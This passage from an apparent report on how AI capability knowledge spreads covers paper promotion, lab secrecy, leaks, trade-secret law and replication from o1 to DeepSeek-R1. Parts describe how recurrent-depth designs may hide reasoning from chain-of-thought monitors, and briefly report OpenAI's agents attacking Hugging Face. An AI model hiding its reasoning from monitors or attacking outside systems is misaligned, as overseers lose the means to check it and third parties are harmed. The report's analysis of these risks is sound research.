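A fifth case is less certain because OpenAI has published so little about it. The week OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, an article in The Information, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, linked the model to a technique called recurrent depth.

An ordinary transformer passes each token once through a stack of layers and then produces the next token. A model with recurrent depth runs some layers several times before it produces the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times, so the data pass through eight layers in all. The model does more computation with the same weights, so it needs less memory than a model with eight separate layers. But repeating a layer adds no capacity to store knowledge, so it is less useful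 than adding a separate layer.

The idea of reusing a model's layers was public well before Astra. Google researchers published the Universal Transformer, which reuses a single layer, in 2018. In February 2025, a preprint described Huginn, an experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters that was trained to repeat its middle layers 32 times on average. Huginn's developers also released its weights and code.

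The technique worries safety researchers because a model that does more of its work in the numbers passed from layer to layer may write less of it in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. People and monitoring programs can read that text, but they can't read the numbers.

OpenAI's researchers have confirmed the report in substance, though only in passing. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. They said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible, which suggests that it does use the design. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later. He wrote on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models,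 including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*). That depth would fit a small number of loops or an ordinary deep model equally well.

OpenAI's own publications from that week don't connect Astra's architecture to the decline in monitorability. The *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the model, concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor but doesn't mention recurrent depth. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the decline to other causes, including that models have become much better at solving problems without writing anything down. Three days later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still listed the design under "architecture rumors". He also doubts that looping can hide a chain of thought, because reusing layers adds computation before each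 token just as extra ordinary layers do, and a larger model would have the same effect.

OpenAI very probably uses some form of recurrent depth in Astra, but it has not published how many layers repeat, how often they repeat, or where the idea came from. The idea's origin matters most for tracing how the method spread. The timing suggests that OpenAI adopted it from the Huginn preprint, which appeared nineteen months before Astra's release, but OpenAI's researchers may have started from the 2018 work or from their own experiments. In that case, the preprint contributed little or nothing.

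### What gets a paper noticed

People with large social media followings appear to have a strong influence on which AI papers get cited. *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg et al., 2024) examined more than 8,000 papers shared on X by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who post selected new research, and matched them with other papers of the same year, venue and topic. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times that of the matched papers.

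That comparison can't separate the effect of a post from the judgement of the person who posted it. Both men read very many papers and presumably share the ones that look important. Matching papers by topic doesn't solve this problem, because two papers on the same topic can differ greatly in quality.

An experiment can remove selection bias by choosing at random which papers to promote. For *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Trevor Branch and colleagues, life scientists with large Twitter followings, repeatedly drew five articles from the same month of a journal, tweeted one at random and left the other four alone. They tweeted 110 articles in all, from 11 journals. Three years later the tweeted articles had 7% to 12% more citations, depending on the database, a difference that could be due to chance. *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*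 (2021), an earlier trial in heart and chest surgery by Jessica Luc and colleagues, found a large effect, with tweeted articles gaining an average of 3.1 citations in a year and the others 0.7. But that trial covered only 112 articles and counted citations for only a year.

Branch also found that right after a tweet, people downloaded the article 2.6 to 3.9 times as often as articles the team had not tweeted. For tracking capability knowledge, downloads are more useful than citations because people can apply a method without citing it. Promoting a hazardous paper could therefore triple its readers while barely changing its citation count.

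A paper's position in a daily list also has a lasting effect on how often it is cited. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computing, lists each day's papers in the order they were submitted. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list received a median of 83% more citations than papers lower down. Much of that difference came from authors who timed their submissions to get the top place, and who may have had better papers. But papers that seemed to have landed there by accident still had a 44% advantage. These figures are old and come from physics. AI researchers now face far longer daily lists, which probably makes position, or a recommendation from someone they follow, matter more.

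### Papers recognised late

Bibliometricians use the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that go unnoticed for decades and then become important. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues searched 22 million articles for them, using a score that needs no arbitrary cut-off for how long a paper must go unnoticed.

The score compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its count in the first year to its count in its best year. For each year in between, the score adds the gap between the line and the actual count, divided by the actual count, or by one if the count is zero. Suppose a paper gets no citations in its first five years and ten in the sixth. The line runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, so the gaps add up to 20, and the score is 20. A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores zero.

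Ke and colleagues found that papers' scores for delayed recognition ranged continuously from ordinary to extreme, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, so milder cases are common. Many of the most extreme papers became influential in a different discipline from the one they first appeared in. Similarly, neural network researchers in the 1980s needed a method that control theorists already had.

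A paper also scores zero on this measure if nobody ever cites it or if all its citations come in the first year. The method identifies papers that were neglected at first and cited later, but it can't distinguish a still-neglected paper that deserves attention from one that doesn't.

### Sampling the papers nobody noticed

Like the famous theses, the four methods in the table are a biased sample, and their short delays are not evidence about equally good methods that went unnoticed.

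Researchers could estimate how many preprints anyone uses by drawing a random sample of, say, 500 machine-learning preprints from 2021 and checking what became of each one. Estimating how many contain a valuable method that everyone has missed is much harder. If one preprint in 1,000 does, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of containing none. Finding none would suggest that the true share is below roughly 0.6%. But if 20,000 such preprints appeared that year, an invented but plausible figure, there could still be up to about 120 overlooked methods. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one at a rate of one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 preprints.

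Someone would then have to judge the preprints, which takes more than reading them. Competent people read about Muon and still didn't know whether it would work in a large model until Moonshot paid to test it in one. At a week each, 3,000 preprints would take one engineer around sixty years. Testing would take less work if experts first picked out the promising preprints, but they might pass over the same papers their colleagues passed over in 2021.

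A sample of preprints would also miss the blog posts and Reddit threads where three of the four methods began. Nobody keeps a complete list of such posts to sample at random, and many have disappeared. The rotary embedding and the Reddit methods later got preprints, but partly because people were already interested in them.

Secrecy distorts the count in the other direction. If a company takes a method from a forgotten preprint and tells no one, the preprint looks unused. If The Information had not run its story, a researcher checking on the Huginn preprint in September 2026 could easily have concluded that no leading company had used the idea.

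## How internal reports and company secrets get out

OpenAI has said so little about Astra's design that outsiders have had to work out what they can from a news story and a few posts on X. This would have been unusual for an AI laboratory a decade ago, when technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*). Much of that openness has since gone. More capability knowledge now starts out in internal reports, and some of it reaches outsiders by routes the company didn't choose.

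### How laboratories came to publish less

Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. ChatGPT's success surprised Google, and in early 2023 the company began holding back AI papers until it had had the chance to use the findings in its products, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which drew on Washington Post reporting. One reason was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

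OpenAI was also sharing less of its research. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share so much, because it makes no sense to give away a technology that will become extremely powerful. His argument was about safety, while Google's concern was competition. Either concern leads companies to withhold papers, and outsiders usually can't tell which one was the reason.

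Albergotti found that by February 2024 some leading companies were asking employees to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic still promised to publish all its safety research but withheld its capability findings for competitive reasons. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Albergotti that large companies still released many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

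In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. That is a useful head start, given that Alibaba had put a Reddit user's method into its Qwen-7B model about five weeks after the post appeared.

By 2026 companies were announcing much more about what their models had achieved than about how they had built them. DeepSeek and Moonshot were exceptions, and published detailed accounts of their work on GRPO and Muon. In October, according to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI announced a refutation of a famous conjecture in computer science and agreed to make all the raw data behind it public, but it has not done the same for Astra.

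Companies sometimes keep knowledge to themselves that does nobody any good. According to Albergotti, IBM conceived a simpler kind of processor, called RISC, in 1975 but set it aside because it had no business use. Berkeley researchers found out about it five years later and spent years developing it with government money. Nearly every smartphone now has a RISC processor.

### Technical reports, court files and departing staff

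The know-how behind an AI model is harder to contain than the model's weights, which are files a company can lock away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that this know-how is scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Some of it is short enough to pick up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

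Companies deliberately disclose some of their internal knowledge in technical reports. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. But it did disclose that it had accurately predicted the model's final training error from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. A rival could not build GPT-4 from this, but one deciding whether to spend a hundred million dollars on a large training run could learn that small runs are a good guide to the result.

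Lawsuits can reveal information that companies would rather leave out. In January 2025, a federal court in California unsealed filings in a copyright case that a group of authors brought against Meta. The filings included internal messages about training Llama models on books from LibGen, an online library of pirated copies. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA had listed its data sources, including its collections of books, but the papers on later versions described the data only in general terms.

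Trade-secret cases usually reveal less, because the owner asks the court to seal the technical details. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, describes a Texas appeal between two companies that have worked on self-driving trucks. CreateAI was a pioneer in the field but wound down its American trucking business. Its former chief executive founded Bot Auto, which carried on with the technology. CreateAI sued Bot Auto, accusing it of taking trade secrets that included methods for categorising and labelling the road data used to train the trucks. The court's opinion mentions these methods but does not give enough detail for a reader to reproduce them.

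The case also shows why staff moves are hard to police. An engineer who changes jobs can leave every document behind and still remember which experiments failed, which may save the new employer months of work. Companies increasingly sue in response, a trend that lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute to fierce competition for AI engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology.

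Brown adds that a secret can lose its value even if it never gets out. The best methods for making vacuum tubes were worth much less once transistors arrived, and know-how for one generation of machine learning may be of little use in the next. If an engineer takes such knowledge to a rival, it may be out of date before a court decides who owns it.

### Leaks and theft

The best-known leaked AI document contained few technical secrets. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a memo by a Google engineer under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI" ("moat" is business slang for a lasting advantage over competitors). The engineer argued that people working on freely available models were quickly catching up with both companies. Most of his evidence was a timeline of public events, including the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights that March. The memo was newsworthy mainly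 because it showed that someone inside Google held this view. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said he disagreed with the conclusion, so the memo was poor evidence of what the company thought.

Anthropic accidentally leaked its own internal material twice within about a week in spring 2026. In late March, Fortune reported that a badly configured publishing system had left thousands of unpublished files open to anyone, including a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. Days later, the company released an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct about half a million lines of source code. Copies spread within hours, too fast for Anthropic to recall them.

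Neither leak included a model's weights. The draft mainly revealed to rivals that Anthropic had made a large advance. The code was probably more useful, because it showed how experienced engineers had built a working product around a model, in detail that papers leave out.

A leak through a chat service could reveal more. According to thezvi, security testers looking for flaws to fix got into Anthropic's Slack in October 2026 through weaknesses in other companies' software. Anthropic does much of its work in Slack, so a thief who got in the same way would have found engineers explaining to one another in plain language what worked and what failed.

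Most documented thefts have been much less sophisticated. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had pasted the contents of internal files into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. In November a Brooklyn jury convicted the Chinese company Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets from American technology companies, but acquitted it of racketeering. Huawei expects to appeal. Legal 500's *The Huawei Verdict* (2026) describes testimony that an engineer had entered a competitor's trade-show booth to photograph equipment and that Huawei had hired a professor to get access to a circuit board.

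The accusations against an OpenAI engineer remain unproven. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October 2026, after the company found a recorder hidden in an executive meeting room. ACS's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Dagens PS's *Åklagare* (2026) reports that prosecutors claimed in November that investigators had found more than 160 hours of audio on his computer, and that some of it might concern trade secrets. The engineer denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, his home country, and a prosecutor said at an earlier hearing that he knew of no evidence of economic espionage so far. If the recordings contain technical discussions, they may include knowledge that OpenAI had never written down.

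### The dispute over outside evaluators

Outside evaluators see confidential material with the company's permission. AI companies let them test models before release or investigate after something goes wrong, and in September 2026 the companies also promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

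But in private negotiations, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to competitors. Proposed safeguards included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

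Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

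The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The last demand reflects how much they depend on the companies. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so.

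That summer, two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack the AI company Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They conceded that in making judgement calls they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

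Reuters reported no case in which an evaluator had taken secrets to a rival, but the fear is reasonable because a short conversation can be enough to reveal one. The facts a company most wants to protect are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, competitors would like to know whether Astra reuses its layers, and so would anyone trying to judge how much of the model's reasoning people can still read.

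A company or evaluator can publish part of a report and withhold the rest. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, discuss software that makes decisions about things like loans and jobs, but much of their argument applies here too. They warn that a company may claim trade secrecy to hide poor work, so nobody should accept the claim at face value. They also propose giving different audiences different information. For example, an evaluator could send the full report to a regulator and publish a version that omits the training details and marks each cut. A company could then still keep its methods from the public, but it would find it harder to hide embarrassing results.

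### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

A rival can also gain a lot from an announcement that omits the method. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It solved 74% of the problems on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored about the same as the latest version of o1. The replication lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its reproduction by another group, was 130 days.

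OpenAI had disclosed that it trained the model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. It had also disclosed that the results kept improving with more of this training, and improved again when the model had longer to think. These facts were useful to competitors, but OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full chain of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

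Such an announcement changes how a rival should interpret its own failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory thinks a method has a 50% chance of working, and that if it does work, exactly one of ten ways of attempting it will succeed. The laboratory tries eight ways and all fail. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is now only about 8%, so the laboratory might sensibly give up. But if it knows that someone else has succeeded, it can be sure that one of the last two ways works. Its next attempt then has a 50% chance, and it needs at most two more attempts.

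Much of what DeepSeek needed was already in public papers. Researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out their steps, and that training a model on its own successful reasoning improves it further. DeepSeek itself had published GRPO, the training method it used. But nobody outside OpenAI knew which of several plausible approaches would keep working at a large scale.

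| Part of the method | Where it stood before R1 |
|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning steps | In public papers since 2022 |
| The training algorithm, GRPO | In DeepSeek's preprint of February 2024 |
| Evidence that more training keeps helping | In OpenAI's announcement of September 2024 |
| Which kind of reward to use | Several published candidates, no public answer at this scale |
| How to keep the reasoning readable | DeepSeek had to work it out |

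DeepSeek reported that it had tried some of the published candidates without success. One came from a well-known 2023 paper, in which OpenAI researchers trained a separate model to judge every step of a solution. Another was a method for searching through possible solutions, similar to the way programs play Go. Simple automatic checks worked better. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests, and rewarded the model if the answer was right or the code passed.

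With those rewards alone, DeepSeek's base model went from about 16% to 71% on AIME, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The engineers fixed this by first training the model on thousands of readable examples and then adding a reward for keeping to one language. Moonshot presented its own model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1, and had also trained it without judging each step or using the search. Both companies thus arrived at similar methods within months of the announcement.

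It is uncertain how much of this speed came from the announcement. DeepSeek had been training models to reason about mathematics since at least the beginning of 2024, and it released a preview of R1 only ten weeks after o1, which suggests that it had a head start. It might have got there a little later without the announcement. OpenAI also told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, although its web data might include text written by OpenAI's models. Since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, copying outputs can't easily explain R1's own reasoning, which was the part that mattered most.

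### When the law stops protecting a secret

No government office examines a trade secret before it gains protection, as Mayer Brown's *Protecting AI Assets and Outputs with IP Strategies in a Changing World* (2025) notes, so a court decides whether the information qualifies only when somebody sues. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because competitors don't generally know it and because it is not "readily ascertainable" by proper means.

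Owners can fail the first requirement through carelessness. *AI in Litigation* (Collier, Glenn and Swart, 2026) discusses *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which a woman claimed that OpenAI had misappropriated methods she had typed into ChatGPT herself. The court dismissed the claim because she had given the information to a company with no duty to keep it confidential.

"Readily ascertainable" in trade secret law is close to what this report calls effectively public. The official comment on the model law that most American states have adopted gives the example of information in trade journals, reference books or published materials. What a competitor could learn by taking a product apart can remain a secret if the process is slow and expensive. Courts in trade secret cases therefore consider the time and money a competitor would need, whereas the patent courts counted a single catalogued thesis in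 Freiburg as public. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, leaves the phrase out of its definition of a trade secret, but a defendant there can still argue that the information was readily ascertainable.

A company can also protect a training recipe as a secret even if every part of it is in a preprint somewhere, as long as competitors would struggle to find the particular combination. Most of what DeepSeek worked out for R1 would have qualified if the company had not disclosed it.

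AI makes this test harder to meet, because it reduces the time and money a competitor needs to obtain the information. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the trade-secrets lawyer John Marsh predicts that courts will treat more information as too easily obtained to protect. Customer lists are likely to be affected, since an AI system can assemble something similar from public sources. Training recipes seem safer for now. An AI system may be able to list the plausible ones in an afternoon, but someone still has to pay for the training runs that show which one works.

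Federal trade secret law expressly permits independent derivation and reverse engineering, so a company has no claim against a rival that honestly rediscovers its method, however well the company guarded its files.

### Whether AI can rediscover what companies hide

Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks this kind of rediscovery will become common. In a talk released on 13 November 2026, he argued that secrecy will be a less effective defence than it used to be, according to ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*. Companies and states have kept their lead by keeping their technology secret, but once AI can do research by itself, a competitor may reach the same technology without stealing anything. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, reports that when Achiam announced in July that he was leaving OpenAI, he said the whole world now knew the "secret" of AI's potential.

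The most striking example in his favour is OpenAI's refutation in October of the exponential time hypothesis. Computer scientists had long believed this hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that certain logical puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow, whatever the method. Anthropic posted its own refutation, which it said Claude alone had found, and dated the discovery to 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's. The two companies' formulas are roughly the same. If both proofs survive checking, keeping either one secret would have achieved nothing.

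AI systems are also getting better at copying finished products. METR and the research institute Epoch built MirrorCode, a test in which a model has to reimplement an existing complex program by itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, describes the results as better than most people would expect. But someone copying a program can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's, which isn't possible with a competitor's training recipe.

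The best evidence on the other side is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They studied why some of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored higher than others on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They used a regression, a statistical method for separating influences, to divide each score into the effects of training computation, release date and the company that made the model, plus a remainder for the individual model. The release-date effect captures methods that spread to everyone, and they call the company effect "secret sauce".

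The company effect accounted for 14% to 18% of the differences between models. Small developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as some companies to reach the same performance. By comparison, progress shared by all developers cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.5 over the whole period. At the frontier, however, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times more computation would raise a model's score on the exam from 50% to about 69%. Shared progress would raise the same model's score to about 67%, and the largest company advantage would raise it to about 80%. The computation behind the top models grew roughly 5,000-fold, which would raise the score from 50% to about 95%.

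The company effect includes good engineers and good data as well as secret methods, so calling it "secret sauce" overstates the role of secrecy. Microsoft had the largest advantage, probably because of its small Phi models. It had published papers explaining that it trained them on specially made, textbook-like text, but it did not release most of that text, so competitors could read about the method without having the data.

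These results don't refute Achiam, because he was talking about what comes next and the data end in March 2025, when AI systems did little research by themselves. The regression also gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so it can't distinguish a secret that lasted two years from a series of secrets that each leaked after three months and was replaced. A series of short-lived secrets would fit what happened with o1 well. It would also fit the observation in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download, have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year.

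The study suggests that leaked methods would most help a group with little money build small, cheap models, where secret methods make the most difference. Such a group couldn't train a frontier model even with the complete recipe, because it lacks the computers. Rediscovery by AI seems likely to favor the companies with the most computers instead, at least at first, since they can run the most research agents and test the most ideas. Secrecy may therefore fail early between large laboratories but continue to work for some time against everyone else.

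Even a delay of months can matter a great deal to those who see AI as a contest between states. *Lock Down the Labs*, from *Situational Awareness*, calls for treating the laboratories' most important secrets like the blueprints of a bomber or a nuclear submarine. If Achiam is right, such protection gains less time every year, but that time would be worthless only if rediscovery were much faster than anyone has yet shown it to be.

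Fear of rediscovery may make people more secretive, and not only in companies. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a passage Willison (2026) quoted in September, complained that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Researchers therefore have reason to stop sharing promising directions. OpenAI kept secret how it built o1 but announced that it worked. On Tao's account, that is no longer enough, and a group that wants to stay ahead also has to hide what it is working on.

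## What a reader still needs after finding the document

The paper on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, described the network's design, the training process and the settings, yet nobody who openly set out to copy the model succeeded for two years. Readers still needed the computers and people who knew how to run a training job of that size. OpenAI later revealed little about how it built o1, yet DeepSeek soon matched it.

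### Two years to copy GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier traced the reasons for this delay in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, from public sources, and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He classed seven of the nine as GPT-3-like, meaning roughly that they were similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose, at least as capable, and trained with at least 10^23 operations. Companies rarely published their costs, so he estimated them and gave ranges that he was 90% confident contained the true figures.

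DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. The first open equivalent, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. Meta released the training code to everyone, but researchers had to apply for the weights. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, the largest shortfall Cottier would accept in a replica.

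| Cottier's estimates (90% range) | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the fall in cost came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Even at the lower price, computing was the main obstacle to building such a model, followed by expertise. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Data and ideas were smaller obstacles because data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public.

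Cottier also estimated how far money could make up for missing expertise. With only about $2 million for computing, a team could afford very few failed runs, so perhaps three to seven laboratories in the world had the people and machines to copy GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could afford to make mistakes, so four people with two years' relevant experience between them would have been enough. A team with enough money can therefore make up for some of what a paper leaves out by paying for mistakes that an experienced engineer would have avoided.

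### Why publicity mattered more than software

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped other developers, followed by donated computing and then open-source training software. Publicity didn't show anyone how to train such a model, but Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers. GPT-3 gave them the convincing reason they had lacked to commit so much of those resources to a very large language model.

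Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale, about six months would have passed before anyone else made either discovery. He estimates that the lack of open-source training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and the volunteers at EleutherAI by about two months. His ranges are wide and overlap (1 to 18 months for the papers, 1 to 6 months for EleutherAI's missing code), so the ranking is mostly his judgement. He admits that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition, and that his cases all come from one narrow field.

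The ranking also depends on who is trying to build the model. Software made little difference to Google. Public information alone was not enough for EleutherAI, which could train its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, only because CoreWeave, a young cloud company, let it use chips for free.

Cottier's term "diffusion cascade" describes how a model spreads because the things needed to build it spread first. OpenAI did not release GPT-3 or the software used to train it, but Nvidia published its own training software, Megatron-LM, and both Meta and EleutherAI built on it. EleutherAI also took its training settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for good ones, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month.

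A company that judges each release separately will therefore underestimate its effect. Judging an obscure thesis on its own has the same problem. The thesis may describe a method that nobody can use for lack of data or a software library. Years later, someone else may make the method usable by publishing the missing part, perhaps without the thesis's author ever knowing.

### What authors leave out

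Much of the expertise that Cottier ranked second is tacit knowledge. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow the sociologist Harry Collins and divide it into three kinds. The first is details that authors omit, such as which existing component they adapted, because they assume readers know the earlier work. The second kind comes from practice, such as recognizing from a training log that something has gone wrong. The third is a field's shared habits, such as the usual way to prepare a dataset, which nobody thinks to write down.

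Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge in a form that a program can use. A decision is tacit if a reader can't settle it from the paper alone but can after adding, in order, the papers it cites and their code, the results of running an attempt, and the code and results of many related projects. Their system, PaperRepro, follows the same stages. It borrows code from cited work, runs and repairs the program, and looks for practices that related projects share. On 40 recent papers, its versions differed in performance from the authors' own code by about 10% on average.

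This is a good result, but the definition makes it easier to achieve because it covers only knowledge that a reader can recover from public traces and excludes what exists only in people's heads. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi studied relied on a good deal of that unwritten knowledge. PaperRepro also needs cited papers with public code, so it would have less to work with if it started from an old thesis in a neglected field.

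Even a careful paper can be read in several ways. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and 11 contained at least one ambiguity that allowed more than one way to do the analysis. For one study, the researchers found twelve workable versions of the method, which gave distances between 2.16 and 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one gave the published figure of about 2.70. A reader checking the paper can try different versions until the number matches, but a reader applying the method to a new problem has no published number to compare with.

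AI agents may not notice that anything is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to add to an existing program without knowing two unwritten conventions that other parts of the program relied on. The agent never looked for them, submitted its work with full confidence and failed every test. The tests made that failure obvious, but when someone trains a language model, a similar mistake may only make the model slightly worse, and the person may blame the method rather than the mistake.

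### Better documentation

AI researchers now publish much more of what a reader needs. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with both public code and public data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

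From these shares they estimate how many papers an outsider could reproduce. An earlier study had succeeded with 86% of papers that came with code and data, and with 33% of those that came with data only. In 2024, 64% of papers were in the first group and 27% in the second:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The improvement is probably real, but the figures are much less certain than they look, because the 86% is six papers out of seven and the 33% is five out of fifteen. Under a standard formula for small samples, the true rates could plausibly be 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, respectively. The language model also checked only whether a paper mentioned public code, not whether the code worked. Coakley and colleagues cite an older survey of 601 computer science papers with shared code, where researchers got the code to run for only 48%.

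Most of the conferences introduced documentation checklists for authors, starting with NeurIPS in 2019, but documentation was already improving. Coakley and colleagues compared the trends before and after for seven kinds of information at each of the five conferences. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, no more than would be expected by chance. Authors seem to share code mainly because their colleagues have come to expect it.

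These figures cover conference papers and don't apply to theses, blog posts or leaked reports, where a reader is more likely to find a description without the code.

### How well AI agents rebuild published work

A reader needs less expertise if an AI agent can turn a paper into a working program. Researchers began to measure this ability systematically in 2025. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) told agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write 8,316 requirements, and an agent's score was the weighted share it met.

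The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting only the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers, leading the humans at first but hardly improving after the first hour. The people and the agents also had clarifying notes from the papers' authors, so 41.4% is probably more than a skilled reader would achieve in that time from the text alone.

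Some kinds of description also help a reader much more than others. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measured this using the contest in which Muon had beaten AdamW. In under a year, contestants had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to less than three. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, agents received the code for one record and tried to match the next. The score is the share of the improvement between the two records that the agent recovered. If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one 8 and the agent's time 9, the score is (10 − 9) / (10 − 8), or 50%.

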